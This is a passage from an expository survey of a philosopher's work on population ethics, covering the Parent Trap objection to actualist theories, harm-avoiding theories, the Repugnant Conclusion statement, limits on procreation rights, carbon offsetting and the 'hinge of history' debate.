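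Conditional Maximization leads to the same result, because only the cure passes its test. If Wilma stayed childless, only she would exist, and 10 is not the best she could have. If she had a miserable child, both would exist, and 11 is not the best total for the two of them.

On Stable Actualism, if Wilma stays childless, the best option for actual people is having the miserable child. That option is not best for the two people who would exist under it, so no option meets Stable Actualism's condition. Hardline Actualism then implies that everything Wilma could do is wrong, including staying childless. Hierarchical Actualism compares the options by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best outcome for the people who would exist under it. Staying childless falls 2 short for Wilma, having a miserable child falls 1 short for the two of them in total, and taking the cure does not fall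 short. Wilma must therefore take the cure and have the child.

On all these theories, Wilma acts wrongly unless she has a happy child, although this leaves her at 2 instead of 10. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. Staying childless becomes wrong merely because she could also have a miserable child, which would itself be wrong. If nobody has to create a happy person when doing so makes no one worse off, it is hard to believe that Wilma has to when it makes her worse off by 8.

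They also give a more realistic example, in which a couple in a poor country would be better off raising a child than staying childless. The couple could also send the child to relatives in a rich country, where the child would have a better life, but they would miss the child dearly. If the child would gain more than the couple would lose, the theories imply that the couple must have the child and send it away.

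In the general version of the case, a childless parent has well-being x. With a worse-off child, the parent has x + i and the child has y. With a better-off child, the parent has x − j and the child has y + k. Here i and k are positive and j is at least zero. Campbell and Kaczmarek hold that the trap arises whenever k > i + j, meaning that the child gains more than the parent loses if the parent has the better-off child instead of the worse-off one.

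This condition is not quite enough. It ensures that having the better-off child is better for the two of them than having the worse-off child, but not that it is at least as good for them as staying childless. If non-existence counts as zero, y + k must also be at least j. Wilma's numbers meet both conditions, since k (11) is greater than i + j (10), and y + k (10) is greater than j (8).

But some numbers meet only the published condition. Suppose a parent has 10 when childless, 11 with a child at −5, and 5 with a child at 3. Then k is 8 and i + j is 6, but the totals are 10, 6 and 8. On Moral Actualism, Conditional Maximization and Hardline Actualism, having the better-off child is also wrong, so the parent cannot avoid wrongdoing. On Hierarchical Actualism, the regrets are 1, 4 and 2, and staying childless is permissible. The trap therefore arises in somewhat fewer cases than the general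 condition suggests, but the argument from Wilma's case still works.

### Objections and repairs

A defender of these theories might say that Wilma is permitted to stay childless only because people have a right to give their own well-being extra weight. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply that none of the theories includes such a right. They also change the case so that the right is irrelevant. In the new case, Pebbles's parent is unrelated to Wilma, and the parent's own well-being is the same whatever happens. Wilma's and Pebbles's levels of well-being are as before. The theories still imply that the parent must create a happy Pebbles and leave Wilma at 2, which is about as hard to accept as the implication in the original case.

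They then try to repair Stable Actualism themselves, with two new rules for cases in which no option meets its condition. No Dilemmas Actualism permits every option in such cases. No Regrets Actualism is more selective. On this rule, one option beats another if the first is best for the people who would exist under the second, and the second is not. An option is permissible only if some option beats it and some option beats that one in turn. Having a miserable child beats staying childless, but taking the cure beats having a miserable child, so Wilma may stay childless. The idea is that she should not have to compare childlessness with an outcome that it would be wrong for her to bring about.

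Both repairs fail in a simpler case. Wilma can stay childless with a well-being of 10, or have a child and get 11, while the child gets −1,000. If she has the child, staying childless would have been best for the two of them, but it is not best for Wilma alone, so no option meets the condition. No Dilemmas Actualism therefore permits both options. No Regrets Actualism also permits both, because each option beats the other. Both views therefore allow Wilma to create a life of extreme misery to gain one unit of well-being.

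Hierarchical Actualism gives the right answer here, since the regrets are 1 and 999. Different theories go wrong in different cases. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that some choice-dependent theory might handle them all, but say it is up to defenders of the approach to find one.

They also do not claim to refute the asymmetry. They note that other theories allow Wilma to stay childless, including the theory that people should minimise total harm, but they do not endorse any of these or call them more plausible overall. If every theory that captures the asymmetry faces devastating objections, they think people must either accept one despite the objections or give up the asymmetry. They mention an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants had intuitions contrary to the asymmetry, although critics dispute whether it was a proper test.

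### Theories about avoiding harm

In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) discuss theories on which an act is wrong only if it results in harm. A person suffers harm if they would be better off under another option, or if their life is miserable and they would not exist under another option. People who never exist cannot suffer harm, so these theories imply the asymmetry.

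On the simplest theory of this kind, people should minimise total harm. Suppose the options are Anne alone at 1, Anne and Bob at 10 each, or Anne at −2,000 and Bob at 1,000. The total harms are 9, 990 and 2,010 respectively, so the agent would have to leave Anne at 1 and not create Bob, although both could have had good lives. Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have developed theories that avoid this result, but Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that every theory of this kind faces another problem.

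| Option | Ella | Many other people |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | do not exist |
| B | 1 | 1 each |
| C | −10 | 1,000 each |

If A and C are the only options, A harms nobody, because Ella would be even worse off under C. So A is permissible, and nobody has to choose C. Adding B should not change this, since it would be bizarre to have to give Ella a worse life to spare her a harm. So at least one of A and B must be permissible, unless all three options are wrong. But A seems wrong, because the only person who exists is miserable when Ella and everyone else could have had good lives. B seems wrong too if enough other people lose enough under it, since each could have had a far better life.

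A defender of these theories could escape by accepting that A is permissible, that adding B creates a duty to choose C, that every option is wrong, or that there is no limit to how much extra harm a permissible act can cause or how many extra people it can harm. Campbell and Kaczmarek think that giving up the limit is the least bad response, though they still consider it a serious problem. One way to give up the limit is to grant absolute priority to people who will exist in any case. Suppose Josie could exist alone with a welfare level of 100, at 101 alongside a new person at 1, or at 99 alongside the same person at 99. Absolute priority for Josie would require the agent to choose the second outcome, which gives Josie two more units than the third but leaves the new person at 1 instead of 99.

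Their wording allows the limit to vary from one set of options to another. Such a limit rules nothing out, because one can always set it above the numbers in the case at hand. The proof needs a fixed limit that applies to every case, which is a stronger but still plausible assumption.

They think the problem extends to the asymmetry itself, because it affects any theory on which nobody has to make a miserable person worse off to create happy people. If nobody has to create happy people even when doing so requires no sacrifice, it is hard to see how anyone could have to do so when it makes Ella worse off. This challenge is broader than the one in the Parent Trap paper, but it does not refute the asymmetry, because the proof covers only theories on which harmless acts are always permissible. The extension to every theory that includes the asymmetry rests on a further, informal argument.

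## Applied and joint work on procreation, climate and the long-term future

Campbell usually tests a theory about creating people by asking whether its implications are too implausible to accept. In 2021 he and 28 other researchers argued that population ethicists had paid too much attention to one such implication, the Repugnant Conclusion. He has also written about more practical matters, including family size, carbon offsets and the long-term future. He wrote the paper on offsets alone and the rest with co-authors, so most of this work is evidence of what he was willing to publish jointly.

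### The 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit first stated the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about populations of ten billion or more in which everyone has an excellent life. For each of them, he wrote, we can imagine a far larger population that would be better, if nothing else differs, although the lives in it are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because it ranks populations by their total well-being. Ten billion people at a well-being level of 100 have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of two trillion, so the theory ranks the larger population higher.

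Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average well-being and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it implies that adding someone with an excellent life makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly better off. Some theorists have proposed a compromise in which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. Dean Spears and H. Orri Stefánsson test such theories in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 3* (2021). They assume that adding people as well off as a professor in a rich country today does not make the world worse, and that humanity has a long and prosperous future. The compromise theories then imply countless instances of the Repugnant Conclusion, though they avoid the general claim.

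Campbell, Spears and Stefánsson all signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, the 2021 statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues. The signatories agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that there is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

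The signatories say that they neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, and they take no position on total utilitarianism or population policy. They also leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Someone could therefore sign while believing that the conclusion is false and that implying it is a serious objection to a theory.

The signatories agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, because people cannot grasp very large numbers, or because they imagine themselves in one of the populations and prefer the one with better lives. Others take the formal proofs in the field as arguments for the conclusion. Another argument is that populations of the necessary size may never be possible, so theories that differ over the conclusion could still have the same implications for every real decision. Some signatories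 doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning to assess the conclusion. Each signatory accepts at least one of the arguments in the statement, and some reject others. Zuber and colleagues do not record who accepts which, so Campbell's reasons are unknown.

If sound, the doubt about large numbers would count against the argument about Ella that Campbell published with Kaczmarek, which depends on adding as many other people as necessary. It would hardly affect the case of Wilma, which involves two people.

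A critic could reply that arguments in population ethics have to stop somewhere, and that the Repugnant Conclusion is as firm a place to stop as any. Parfit himself came to think his earlier reasoning was mistaken, on the grounds that an implausible conclusion is not enough to reject a strong argument. But the signatories concede that he might never have agreed with their three points. Arrhenius and Bykvist, two of Campbell's most frequent co-authors, are not among the 29 signatories, though this does not show that they disagree.

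### A limit on the right to have children

The United Nations' 1994 population conference described deciding the number and spacing of one's children as a basic right of all couples and individuals. In *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022) argue that such a right must have a limit, and that if there is a universal right to have some number of children, that number is no greater than the replacement level. This is the average number of births per woman at which a population keeps its size, slightly more than two. The institute dates the article to 2022, but the journal issue is from 2025.

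In a 2021 version, published in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4*, Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera start from arithmetic rather than from the worse lives or environmental damage that other philosophers have cited in arguing for limits on procreation. If fertility stays above replacement, the population grows exponentially and eventually reaches some physical limit. Estimates of that limit vary enormously, but the three think its exact size matters little.

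The following figures are a simple illustration and do not come from the paper. They start from 8 billion people and assume that half of all children are girls and that everyone survives to have children. With three children per woman, each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last.

| Children per woman | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
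| 2.2 | 12.9 billion | 20.7 billion | 53.8 billion |
| 3 | 60.8 billion | 461 billion | 26.6 trillion |

Ten generations take about 300 years. At three children per woman, raising the limit tenfold would delay the end of growth by fewer than six generations.

The paper draws two constraints on procreation rights from this premise. The first is compossibility, which means that everyone must be able to hold the right at the same time. Suppose two people share a cake and each has a right to eat more than half. Each right makes it permissible for its holder to eat that much and gives the other person a duty not to interfere. But whoever eats more than half prevents the other from doing so, which makes the same act both permissible and impermissible. So they cannot both have the right. Similarly, if enough people have more than two children, it will be physically impossible for others to do the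 same.

One objection is that this reasoning would also abolish the right to choose a spouse or a career, since one person's choice can remove another's options. The three authors answer that these are only liberties, which do not oblige others to stand aside. They add that opportunities to marry, unlike opportunities for large families, start afresh with each generation. They also consider saving the right to a large family by treating it as a mere liberty too, but this would depart significantly from how people usually understand procreation rights. Another option is to build exceptions into the right, but then nobody might be able to know its full content. They leave open whether some such reply succeeds, because their main argument is about equality.

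This second, egalitarian constraint treats the opportunity to have children as a finite resource, like timber or coal. If earlier generations use more than their share, later ones cannot have families as large, an inequality the authors find unjust. They borrow John Locke's idea that people may take from a common stock only if they leave "enough and as good" for others.

The argument is also about having children, not only raising them. Gheaus, in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, bases duties to future people on adults' interest in rearing children they can parent adequately, which adoption could satisfy. Campbell and his co-authors assume that there is some special value in both producing and raising one's own child, and that future people will want this as much as people do now. Anyone who rejects the assumption will find the inequality less troubling.

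An appeal to equality has an advantage that the authors do not mention. The Non-Identity Problem makes it hard to say that earlier generations' large families made later people worse off. An appeal to equality avoids this difficulty because it compares what two generations can do, which does not require anyone to be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some philosophers, however, doubt that inequality matters when it harms nobody.

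The paper is weaker where it moves from what would happen if enough people had large families to what each person has a right to do. If average fertility falls below replacement, some couples can have four children without using up anyone's opportunities. The demographic premise therefore does not rule out a right that most people choose not to use. But it does count against a right that is supposed to hold however many people use it, and the 1994 wording makes no exception for when many people do.

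The authors suggest that having a third child be treated as a privilege, but they do not say it is always wrong. They briefly discuss policies that would be less coercive than China's former one-child policy, such as tradable entitlements to have children, or a personal carbon budget that people could spend on children, travel or other things. They think it would be hard to justify making people who have large families pay compensation, because many act from need or excusable ignorance.

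### Whether offsetting avoids harm

No single couple exhausts the opportunities of later generations, just as no single driver causes climate change. Campbell discusses the climate problem in "Offsetting, Denialism, and Risk", a paper about two claims by the philosopher John Broome. The Institute for Futures Studies published it in 2021, in the same volume as Spears and Stefánsson's paper.

In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome argues that someone who lives a normal life in a rich country probably does serious harm through greenhouse gas emissions, depriving other people of more than six months of healthy life in total. He also argues that people can avoid doing this harm by offsetting their emissions, for example by paying for trees that remove an equal amount of carbon dioxide. Campbell illustrates the idea with people stuck in a tank that is slowly filling with water. If you pour in a litre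 and immediately take out a litre, the water is no higher than before, and you seem to have harmed nobody.

Others deny that one person's emissions do any harm. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares a pleasure drive in a large car to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway. Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so small disturbances can grow into large differences in the weather. Within a few decades, a drive that emits 25 kilos of carbon dioxide would change where typhoons form and who catches cholera, causing some deaths and preventing others.

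Campbell points out that this reply undermines Broome's defence of offsetting. If emissions do harm by disturbing the weather, removing the same amount of gas later does not undo the harm, and the removal is a further disturbance. In the tank, pouring and scooping both make waves, whose peaks drown some people and whose troughs save others, even if the water level ends where it began. The level still matters, because higher water puts everyone at greater risk. Total emissions matter for the same reason, but someone who offsets can no longer claim to have done no harm.

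He proposes replacing the duty to avoid harm with a duty to limit risk. If very small disturbances have such effects, nobody can avoid doing harm, so it makes little sense to demand that people do. But they could still use offsetting to ensure that the harm they can expect to cause by adding greenhouse gases is no greater than the harm they can expect to prevent by removing them.

A difficulty with this proposal is that protecting one stranger does not normally seem to justify endangering another. Campbell suggests that offsetting might be different if it gave each unidentified person as much expected protection as the emissions took away. But if trees take decades to absorb the gas, old people bear the risk from the emissions and die before they can benefit. He says a full defence would have to deal with such cases, and he does not offer one.

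Another contributor to the volume, Paul Bowman, notes that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Walking into a flat slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbours, but it hardly seems wrong. A duty to limit risk therefore needs an account of which risks it covers.

In a paper in the fourth volume from the Institute for Futures Studies, Stefánsson argues that offsetting is not a legitimate way to meet the duty not to cause emissions, and that people therefore have no reason to offset when the same money could do more good elsewhere. If, as Campbell proposes, the duty is to balance the climate risks one creates, a donation to a better charity would not fulfil it, however much good it did. Campbell's objection to Broome is convincing, but his own proposal is only a sketch, and he does not claim that it is correct all things considered.

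### The hinge of history

Parfit thought that the present might be the most critical time in the history of the universe, because if humans are the only rational beings, only we could begin a civilisation that spread across the galaxy and lasted for billions of years. MacAskill (2022) quotes this view and argues against it in "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, which Campbell co-edited. In the working-paper version, he argues that any given time is extremely unlikely to be the most important, and that the evidence for ours is too weak to overcome this. He also argues that people's ability to influence events has been growing, so later generations will probably have more of it. Mogensen (2023), in "The Hinge of History Hypothesis", criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of an influential time ambiguous.

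Which centuries count as critical depends heavily on the definition. Parfit was concerned with a time when humanity's survival is especially uncertain, while MacAskill asks when people can do the most good by spending money directly. A century in which humanity might die out, but nobody could do anything about it, would be critical in Parfit's sense but unimportant in MacAskill's.

Campbell co-wrote *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (2025) with Joe Roussos, Julia Adler, Emma Engström, Karim Jebari and Anders Sandberg. They assess six definitions of the term from philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose a seventh that draws on decision theory. They use three criteria: a definition should centre on human agency, be relevant to decisions, and have implications for the use of resources. None of the definitions fully meets all three. They conclude that the metaphor is rhetorically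 powerful, but that attempts to make it precise either remain vague or fail to guide action.

Roussos and colleagues do not think this weakens the case for dealing with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. A serious risk that people can reduce is worth reducing whether or not some other century matters more. They therefore recommend looking at specific risks and decisions without asking whether this century is the hinge of history.

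The best argument for keeping the concept is that it bears on decisions about timing. According to the EA Forum's *Hinge of history* page, whether we live at a hinge of history may affect whether people should give money now or invest it. Suppose a foundation's money grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation. In 30 years it would have about 4.3 times as much, so waiting would do more good if each unit of money could then do more than about 23 per cent of the good it can do now. To decide, the foundation has to compare the present with later times, which it can't do by looking only at today's risks.

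But this is a weaker idea than a hinge, because the foundation only needs to know how the next few decades compare with one another, not whether any of them is the most important in history. The survey's conclusion about urgent risks therefore stands, though people choosing between spending and saving still need some measure of how influence changes over time.

### Human extinction

In the survey, Campbell and five co-authors claim that existential risks deserve urgent attention, which is the closest he has come in print to a position on human extinction. The procreation rights paper mentions humanity's eventual end, perhaps in the heat death of the universe, but only to set aside the trivial point that the last generation will have no children. Mosquera (2022) discusses extinction separately in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, arguing that very low fertility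 could eventually lead to extinction and is therefore a problem for rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences.

None of the titles PhilPeople lists for Campbell is about human extinction, and he has made no known statement on how bad it would be. If there is a reason to create happy people, extinction is bad partly because it prevents future happy lives. In his work on the procreation asymmetry, Campbell has criticised several arguments against such a reason, but he has not said how strong the reason would be or how it would apply to the survival of humanity.
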